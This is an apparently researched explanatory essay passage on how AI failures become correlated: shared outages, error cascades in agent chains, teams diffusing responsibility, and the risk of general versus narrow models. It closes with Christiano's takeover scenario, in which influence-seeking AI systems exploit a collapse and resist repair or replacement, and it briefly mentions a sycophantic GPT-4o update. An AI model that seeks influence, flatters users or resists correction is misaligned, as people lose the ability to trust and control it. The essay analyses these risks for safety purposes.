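The fault at Anthropic affected seven Claude models at once, along with the company's coding agent and API. Customers whose emergency plan was to switch to another Claude model might therefore have gained nothing.

Nobody has established a common cause. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier. CircleID notes that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which many internet companies rely on, had not reported major problems when journalists checked. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

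The three outages could have been a coincidence. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) describes such outages as common but calls it unusual for all three services to fail at once. If each service had one three-hour outage a week, at random times and independently of the others, all three would be down together about once in 20 years. With two outages a week each, it would happen about once in two and a half years. Outages may also cluster in busy hours, which would make coincidences more likely.

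The services could also have affected each other without sharing any equipment. When Claude and Grok failed, some of their users probably turned to ChatGPT, and a sudden rise in traffic can overload a service. ChatGPT's problems did begin about an hour and a half after the other two services' did, but there is no evidence that extra traffic caused them.

### One configuration change disrupted several OpenAI products

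The cause of an earlier outage is much clearer. OpenAI (2026) describes two disruptions on July 25 that affected ChatGPT, Codex and the API that other companies use to build products on its models. Engineers had changed the settings that control how requests travel between the company's internal services. The new settings didn't work with the running version of one service. That service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so logins and other functions that depended on it failed.

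The first disruption lasted 51 minutes and ended when engineers restored the old settings. They also tried to block the new ones, but a hidden bug in the deployment system stopped the block from working properly. About an hour and a half later, an automatic process installed the faulty settings again and caused a second disruption that lasted 34 minutes.

This failure had both of Perrow's properties. The settings and the blocking bug were separate faults that did more harm together than either would have done alone, and the automatic process acted before anyone noticed that the block had failed. The AI models may have been working perfectly. A hospital that had thoroughly tested the model's answers would have learned nothing about this risk, because the fault was in a service that every product used to identify its customers.

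OpenAI's account shows that one change disrupted several products. OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected or compare the effect on different products, so its account does not show how much harm the change did.

### The CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers

One software fault can disrupt many industries at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations, and banks and payment companies had outages.

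CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff often had to restart each one and delete a file by hand. According to the company, more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online six days later. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't keep up with the backlog of changes.

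CrowdStrike's fault was an ordinary programming error, so it shows how far a shared supplier's mistake can spread, but not how often AI fails. An AI outage should usually be quicker to fix, because the model runs on the supplier's own computers, where engineers can repair it. The outages of July and September 2026 lasted minutes or hours. But if a bad update caused an AI agent to change files on customers' computers, the damage could remain after the supplier withdrew the update, just as computers stayed crashed in 2024 after CrowdStrike withdrew its own.

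*Staged updates* can greatly reduce this kind of harm. The supplier sends a new version to a small share of customers, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike promised staged updates after the incident, and OpenAI plans longer testing and monitoring before a change reaches all its users.

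Releasing an update in stages works best for faults that appear quickly. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed a trial with a small group of users because they liked it. When an update fixes a security hole, a staged release also leaves the customers who receive it last exposed for longer.

### When does a backup work?

A second AI service is a less effective backup if it depends on the same equipment as the first. Suppose an AI service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If a second service is equally reliable and fully independent, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider that both use, they will be down at once for about four and a half hours a year, roughly 20 times as long.

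Customers often can't find out whether two suppliers share a cloud provider. Cornelißen recommends a backup that runs on different infrastructure, that staff have already tried, and that they can switch to without changing code. The most independent option is a model on the customer's own computers. It would usually be weaker than the leading commercial models, but it may be good enough to summarise documents or draft routine letters during an outage.

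The other option is to have people do the work. How well this works depends on how many people are available, whether they are still in practice, and how long the outage lasts. Suppose a hospital's AI system drafts 1,000 letters a day and could manage 1,100 if necessary, while staff can write 300 by hand. A three-hour outage leaves a backlog of fewer than 100 letters, which the system can clear within a day. A three-day outage leaves a backlog of 2,100 letters, which the system needs three weeks to clear at 100 extra letters a day, unless staff continue to help. The consequences of an outage can therefore last much longer than the outage itself, as they did for Delta's passengers.

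### Errors become harder to find as agents pass them on

A failure can also spread when every service is running normally. In a chain of AI agents, each agent works from the previous one's output, often without seeing the original source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a financial report on Boeing. The first agent gives the company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third attributes the increase to supply problems, and the fourth approves the report because its reasoning is consistent.

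To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar built such a chain and planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's answers to 140 questions about company accounts. At each stage, GPT-4o flagged suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones. GPT-4o caught 72% of the errors at the first stage but only 51% at the last one. At the last stage, 24% of the errors escaped both checks.

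In a second experiment, they tested where checks help most:

| Checks | Planted errors still in the final report |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| One check at the end | 58.4% |
| A check after each of the first three agents | 16.2% |

The comparison makes early checking look more valuable than it is, because the early checks could send corrections to the next agent but the final check could only report a problem. A final check would probably do much better if a company sent faulty reports back for rewriting. The checks also had the correct figures to compare with, which a company would not always have. And the agents ran on models that were already old in 2026.

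Even without checks, about 39% of the errors did not reach the final report, so a chain can also lose errors. The first check caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and the two later checks raised the total to only 76.9%. All three used the same method, so they missed mostly the same errors. A different kind of check might have caught more.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors backwards from the result in 95 failed runs. The median distance between the original mistake and its first visible symptom was five steps. Most often, an agent formed a false belief and passed it to another agent, which then acted on it. In one of the systems studied, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake that no agent had used. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch such mistakes in time.

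### A shared source does more damage than one bad agent

Connections between agents can also stop errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in questions that require information from several documents. They tested three open-weight Qwen models with six ways of organising a team, including voting, debate and a simple chain. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the error, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one did.

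When only one agent received the error, the others still had the correct material and could outvote or correct that agent. If all the agents in a hospital read the same faulty patient record, adding more agents would give much less protection. The largest Qwen model had the highest accuracy before the errors were planted, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the whole team received the faulty material.

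Whether a team of agents makes more mistakes than a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

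In the same paper, the share of tasks that ended in failure was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams of agents as for single agents. The paper also reports that teams whose agents work separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the length of the agents' transcripts.

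### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

An agent can do its own part correctly and still contribute to a bad result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team in which a manager divided it among eight programmers, all using the same model.

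With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set had 28 sepsis patients, so the team's programs missed about 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task did not show the same pattern of more capable models making less safe teams. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a team's behaviour is hard to predict from how the model behaves on its own or in a team on another task.

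Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

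This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility but not proof, because the agents that tested and fixed their programs may also have differed in other ways. The explanation fit the news task less well. All the models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently in teams.

Several obvious remedies didn't reliably close the gap, including having the agents review each other's work and giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code to enforce them. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was then about 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team, averaged across models. Appointing the safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, and writing down the requirements alone raised it by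 15. The written requirements didn't lead to more testing, so they probably worked by making each programmer more cautious.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams all had the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models.

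In the computing test, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and their combined jobs exceeded the shared budget. With Claude Opus 5, agents achieved 7% of the best possible result when they couldn't communicate and 30% when they could message each other, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

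Communication didn't always help. In the clinic test, agents had to fit in urgent patients the same day by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 agents succeeded in about 70% of cases when they could message each other and 81% when they couldn't. In both setups, all of them could read shared patient notes. When information arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts for 80% of the patients they failed to book. Clearer instructions raised the success rate from about 70% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's 84%.

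A third test illustrates the value of slack. Agents placed a shared order for a group, such as a restaurant meal, and one person had a special request. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent received it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran orders that had gone wrong, with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns produced the right order with the rule, compared with 46% without it. An enforced pause like this adds slack between a message and an action that people can't easily reverse.

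Harm can also occur when no agent makes a mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents each chose between two services. One service had failed earlier, and the agents learned that it was working again. They could complete eight jobs only if some agents chose one service and some chose the other. But they had identical instructions and couldn't see each other's choices, so in some cases all nine made the individually sensible choice to move to the recovered service, which left the other idle. Similarly, if many companies programmed their agents to switch to the same backup during an outage, those agents could overload it.

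### What financial regulators worry about

Banks and investors already depend on common suppliers and react to each other's decisions within seconds, so regulators have analysed both ways in which failures spread. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes three dangers that don't require anyone to misuse AI:

- Many banks could use models with the same weakness, misjudge the same risks and lend too cheaply. The Bank compares this with the collective mispricing of risk before the financial crisis of 2008.
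- Trading systems built on similar models or data could buy and sell at the same time, which would make a market fall worse.
- An outage of one or a few widely used models could stop many firms from providing vital services, such as urgent payments.

The Bank also gives reasons why AI might make finance safer. Better analysis could help investors avoid the risky positions that force them to sell in a crisis, and investment products tailored to each client could make portfolios less alike. Open-source models could reduce dependence on a few suppliers, although a flaw in one open-source component could then spread to many firms.

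A year later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she added that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI traders would buy or sell together, so it had not yet estimated the probability or size of the danger.

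The main obstacle to studying how failures spread is a lack of data. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, examined the problem in *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025). According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB found dependence on outside suppliers and correlated market behaviour particularly hard to monitor. Roland (2025), in *Financial authorities' AI monitoring still at an early stage, FSB tells G-20*, gives some reasons: countries define AI differently, their figures are hard to compare, and authorities struggle to judge how critical a given AI service is.

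To estimate the effect of an outage, a regulator would need to know which firms use each model, what they use it for and how quickly they could replace it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms about AI only every two years, so their figures can quickly go out of date. Firms may not know the answers either. In the 2024 survey, about half said they only partly understood the AI they used.

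Regulators have so far done more to define good practice than to enforce it. In June 2026, the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that these cover dependence on a few suppliers and plans for operating during a disruption. British law allows the Treasury to designate a company as a "critical third party", which puts its services to the financial sector under regulators' oversight. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complaining that the powers were "sitting unused", and reports that a minister expected the first decisions that year.

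### Trading halts give people time to react

In a market, selling can cause more selling. Suppose that every $1 billion of sales lowers prices enough to make trading systems sell another *r* billion. An initial sale of *S* then leads to total sales of

*S* + *rS* + *r*²*S* + … = *S* / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, an initial sale of $10 billion grows to $20 billion. If *r* is 0.9, it grows to $100 billion. At 1 or above, selling continues until something outside the loop stops it. When more funds use similar models, more of them are likely to sell in response to the same fall, which raises *r*. A modest increase in similarity can therefore have a large effect if *r* is already high.

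Exchanges can interrupt this process by pausing trading. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an automatic safeguard paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon afterwards and began to rise. American exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except in the last part of the session. If the fall reaches 20%, they close for the day.

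Trading halts can also backfire, because investors who expect one may hurry to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days and seemed to increase the panic. Halts also don't help when an AI outage stops banks from sending payments. Wages and bills still fall due, so the banks need another way to process them.

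## Is one general system riskier than many narrow ones?

A hospital that wants AI to do ten jobs can buy one general model or ten narrow systems. If Yampolskiy's superset argument is right, the general model will have all the failures of the narrow systems and some new ones.

### General and narrow systems make different mistakes

Suppose developers train a narrow program to detect pneumonia using only adults' chest X-rays. It may misread a child's X-ray because children's chests look different. A general model may recognise that the patient is a child and pass the case to a doctor. But it may also read in the referral letter that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia, and then describe signs that aren't in the image. So each system can fail on cases that the other handles correctly.

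The superset premise does hold if the general system uses the narrow one as a tool. A general model that sends every X-ray to the pneumonia program and repeats the answer will have all of that program's failures, except any it detects.

Tests of medical AI support the idea that different systems fail differently. *LiveClin* (2026) followed eight models through the stages of a patient's care. Errors by the best commercial models, such as OpenAI's o3, peaked in the middle, during diagnosis. Errors by open-source models with special medical training clustered at the end, during follow-up, perhaps because those models lost track of long cases. Weaker general models tended to fail early. The groups also differ in size and quality, so medical training may not explain the difference.

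### General models do better in most medical tests

Among studies that compare how often general and specialised models fail, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports the largest gap. General models had a median hallucination-free rate of 76.6%, compared with 51.3% for specialised medical models. The specialised models were slightly more accurate, at 88.7% against 85.2%, but that difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss the difference in hallucinations. One possible explanation is that training on a narrow set of medical data gives a model strong expectations, so it reports what such scans usually show.

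*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested models on 4,844 questions from real meetings where specialists discuss cancer patients. Among nine open-weight models, the medical ones did no better than the general ones. The best medical model, Meditron3-70B, only matched Ministral 3 14B, a general model one-fifth its size. Even the best model overall made unsupported claims at a rate of 11.8%, which rose to 31.5% on one type of question.

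General models also scored highest on *LiveMedBench* (2026), where specialised medical models scored lowest. All the models did worse in niche fields, and even the best often gave advice without asking for missing information. A general model may be better than a specialised one at recognising an unusual case, but it is still more likely to fail on unusual cases than on common ones.

Specialised models outperform general ones on some tasks. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, but it beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that specialised models did better at predictions centred on diagnosis, while general models were stronger on average at dialogue, summaries and broad reasoning. In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical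 LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, every general model scored lower on safety than on effectiveness, while MedGPT, a model designed for medical safety, scored well on both.

General and specialized systems are hard to compare fairly, as a dispute in 2026 shows. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the answers to the public test questions during training. The researchers then added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries, and doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

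Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that this kind of rating favours general models because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann disputes. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the doctors who rated the answers. Ghassemi said there was too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

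These comparisons only partly test the superset argument. Most of the specialised models are language models that cover much of medicine, so they are much broader than a program that only reads chest X-rays, and many began as general models. The studies also measured each model's error rate but didn't test whether its failures in different jobs happened together. They do show that a general model can make fewer errors than a specialised one in the specialised model's own field, which contradicts a strict reading of the superset argument.

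### Narrow systems can fail where they meet

A hospital that buys separately for each role can choose the best system for each. In *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital, GPT-5 was consistently good across departments, but the much smaller Qwen3-30B did better than other leading models in general surgery, finding 80% of the correct diagnoses. Qwen3-30B is also a general model, so this is evidence for choosing a system for each role rather than for specialised training.

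The disadvantage of using many narrow systems is that somebody must connect them. Ten systems can have up to 45 connections between pairs, and each connection can produce a wrong result even if both programs work correctly. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave thruster data in imperial units and another processed it as metric. In a hospital, one system might record a child's weight in pounds and another might calculate a dose as if the number were in kilograms, which would result in 2.2 times the correct dose. A general model that processes the whole record might detect the error because 40 kilograms would be a very unusual weight for a four-year-old.

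Ten separate contracts don't rule out a common-cause failure either, because all ten suppliers may use the same open-weight model or the same cloud company.

Some developers combine general and specialist models. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a system in which specialist models and a general model each examine a case, and a doctor is brought in when they disagree. The system would still miss errors that the models share, and it adds a new shared component, the part that compares their answers. Dividing up the work may help even without specialist models. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that in stroke care, a team of AI agents had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a model working alone.

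### One fault reaches every role, but so does one repair

Suppose the general model and each narrow system all develop one fault a year, but the general model's fault affects all ten roles. While a role is faulty, its staff have a 10% chance of noticing each day. The repair then takes five days.

| | Ten narrow systems | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| Faults a year | 10 | 1 |
| Roles affected by each fault | 1 | 10 |
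| Average time until someone notices | 10 days | 1.5 days |
| Time to repair | 5 days | 5 days |
| Faulty days a year, added up over all roles | 150 | 65 |
| Share of the year in which all ten roles are faulty | Almost zero | 1.8% |

The general model does less total harm here because ten groups of staff can notice the same fault, and one report gets it fixed for all of them. But with the general model, nothing works properly on about six and a half days a year, which almost never happens with the narrow systems. The hospital has to decide whether fewer faulty days are worth the risk of everything failing at once.

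The general model's advantage in this example disappears if it develops more than about 2.3 faults a year, or if each repair takes longer than about 13 days. Repairs could well take longer, because a change to the model's weights can affect every role and developers should test all ten before releasing it. Developers can return to an older version faster, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, but customers then lose any improvements in the new version.

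Detection may also be slower than in the example. Each department may think the problem is only its own and not warn the others, so each would have to find it separately. The average role would then be faulty for 15 days, the same as with the narrow systems.

Noticing a fault quickly matters much less when the harm is immediate and irreversible. If a fault deletes a department's records as soon as it appears, noticing it on the second day doesn't help. Both arrangements lose ten departments' records a year on average, but the general model loses all ten on the same day. Narrow systems are safer in this case because when one fails, the other nine departments can still work and help the tenth.

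Another advantage of a shared model is that wide use brings faults to light sooner. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 100,000, and one in ten of those harmed reports it. On average, ten people are harmed by the time of the first report, however many patients there are. That report would take about a day for a model used with a million patients a day, but almost three years for a hospital program used with 1,000 a day. If 1,000 hospitals had separate programs with the same fault and didn't share reports, about 10,000 people would be harmed by the time every hospital had received one. With a shared model, a single report could protect patients at every hospital, provided the developer acts on it.

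A shared general model tends to be safer when people notice faults quickly, developers can fix them quickly, and the harm is reversible. Separate narrow systems tend to be safer when a fault can do permanent damage before anyone reacts, or when the roles back each other up.

### Does every safety system eventually fail?

Yampolskiy's forecast about superintelligence concerns the extreme case, a failure that no one can repair. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail. They support it with many examples, including picked locks, robbed bank vaults and hacked computers. People can usually improve an ordinary security system after it fails, but the safety mechanisms of a superintelligent system would have to work every time, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that no mechanism can.

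Some people think narrow AI could provide most of the benefits people want from general AI without the same danger. But they see no practical way to stop people from building general systems.

Their "theorem" has no mathematical proof. They write that if a security system has not failed, "just wait longer", so no amount of success could refute the claim. Their examples show that many locks and prisons have failed, but not that every lock fails before its owner replaces it.

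The argument becomes testable if we express it as a yearly risk. If *p*ₜ is the chance of catastrophe in year *t*, given that none has happened before, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the risk is the same every year, this approaches certainty as *n* grows, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect, but it doesn't if the risk falls fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which never exceeds 2%.

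| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | Just under 2% | Just under 2% | Just under 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |

As long as no single year's risk is 100%, catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. Even then, the certainty may matter little in practice. In the last row, the yearly risk falls slowly enough that the total is infinite, but the chance of a catastrophe would still be below 50% after far longer than the present age of the universe.

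"Eventually" therefore matters less than how large the risk is now and how it changes. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) makes a related point about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. He argues that people who calculate the value of reducing this risk often mistakenly focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period.

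### What could make the risk fall or rise?

Flying became safer largely because investigators learned from accidents. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker reply that nobody could learn from an accident that left no survivors. But *On Controllability of AI* accepts that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems, even if they get only one at the hardest case. How much those attempts help depends on whether their lessons still apply to a system that is smarter than its testers. If they do, each generation of models could make the next one safer, but otherwise years without a catastrophe would be poor evidence that the risk had fallen.

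Most of the danger could also come at the moment somebody first runs a superintelligent system. If the chance of catastrophe at that moment were 10% and the later risk were negligible, the total risk would be about 10%. Yampolskiy's argument that there is only one chance would then matter a great deal, but his argument that everything eventually fails would add almost nothing.

Economists have studied similar questions about technology in general. In an early paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with technology that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend heavily on safety. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) find that under broad conditions, the best policy produces an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises and then falls. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less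 and survival more, so they give up more consumption for safety.

This result depends on safety spending working well. A comment in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* notes that Aschenbrenner's model assumes safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if returns to research diminish quickly and risk grows strongly with the size of the economy. For AI, the risk could rise if developers release more powerful models faster than they learn to control them, or if people give those models more roles and lose the ability to take over from them.

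In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger also expect the danger to peak. They agree with Yampolskiy that failures will become more likely and more serious for a while, and they estimate that the danger will be greatest between the creation of the first AI that can improve itself and the point when an AI, or a group of AIs, gains power over the world. They expect the danger to decline after that because the main remaining failure would be for the ruling AI to stop working, which they think is unlikely.

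This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it isn't very reassuring. If the ruling AI has bad goals, later failures may be fewer only because people have already lost everything. If it has good goals, a rare failure could still be enormous. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if such an AI stopped, everything it controlled would stop too, perhaps including critical infrastructure. They also expect bugs to become harder to find as the system grows more complex. Failures could therefore become less likely but more severe, as may have happened with nuclear power.

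They also think a less centralised design would cope better with bugs but would be more prone to wars between AIs. Their paper lists ways in which narrow AI could cause a global catastrophe, such as a mistaken command to a large robot army. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy likewise argues that several superintelligent systems would be harder to make safe than one, so on his view dividing up the work wouldn't solve the problem.

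### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a route to catastrophe that doesn't require one system to become far more powerful than everything else. In his account, developers train many AI systems and keep those that perform well. Some of these systems may seek influence for its own sake, and they would perform well in training because being useful is a good way to gain influence.

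At first these systems do helpful work. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People understand the danger in general terms, but fixing it is expensive, and they may wait for a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act.

Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a local shock, and some systems fail because conditions no longer resemble those in their training. Their failures make conditions even less familiar for other systems, so more of them fail. Frightened people make mistakes too. Meanwhile, the influence-seeking systems no longer gain by cooperating, because they can expect more power after the collapse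 than before it.

Only part of this story requires AI systems to have bad goals:

| Step | Is dependence on AI enough? |
|---|---|
| People can no longer do critical work without AI | Yes |
| A shock creates unfamiliar conditions and some systems fail | Yes |
| Those failures disrupt other systems | Yes |
| Systems stop cooperating because they would gain from a collapse | No, they must want influence |
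| Systems resist when people try to repair or replace them | No, they must want influence |

The first three steps could cause a terrible disaster, but people might still recover. If the AI systems that run food deliveries, payments and hospitals all failed in an earthquake, engineers could try to restart them without opposition. Christiano writes that his scenario differs from an ordinary accident mainly because it leaves behind powerful systems that seek influence and that people probably can't get rid of.

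Replacing one general model with many narrow systems might not prevent this. Christiano's concern applies whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy of interacting systems, and he thinks a messy, distributed world would give influence-seeking systems more opportunities. However, he is describing systems that understand the world well enough to plan, so a program that only looks for pneumonia could fail in the earthquake but couldn't decide to exploit the collapse.

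### Would the systems turn against people together?

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which would give them reason to police each other. The world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, for example, but that doesn't make such coups likely. Another commenter replied that systems might gain more from a collapse than from following the rules, especially if they expected people to take back control later. The systems wouldn't need to coordinate closely, just as many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without a common plan. Neither commenter said how many systems would have to act together or how powerful each would have to be.

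The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have long studied what happens when a person (the principal) hires someone (the agent) who knows things the principal doesn't. The agent can often keep some extra benefit, called an agency rent. Hanson argued that economists haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He suggested, for example, that a child who inherits a kingdom is not obviously worse off with cleverer advisers. Most of the economists' models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in them are usually modest.

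*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a post co-written by Tom Davidson, tests that objection. It reports Christiano's view that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. In that scenario, AI systems could grow rich on these rents, as workers do on wages, and the main harm would come later if they used that wealth in a conflict with people. Economic models measure how much an agent can keep, but not what it then does with the money.

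Principal-agent models also leave out much of what makes AI worrying. A wide search found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out harmful surprises. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that greater intelligence automatically makes an agent more harmful, but it is weak evidence about agents that can do things their principals did not foresee.

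A similar disagreement concerns AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* argues that powerful narrow AI should help people steer the future in many ways. A reply in the comments accepts this but argues that human reasoning could lose influence relative to automated reasoning even while people benefit enormously.

Depending on AI could be dangerous even if no system has bad goals, whether the systems are general or narrow. None of these replies removes that danger. People could reduce it by keeping enough staff, skills and simple equipment to run critical services without AI. Christiano expects this would take a deliberate, large-scale effort and might be very expensive.
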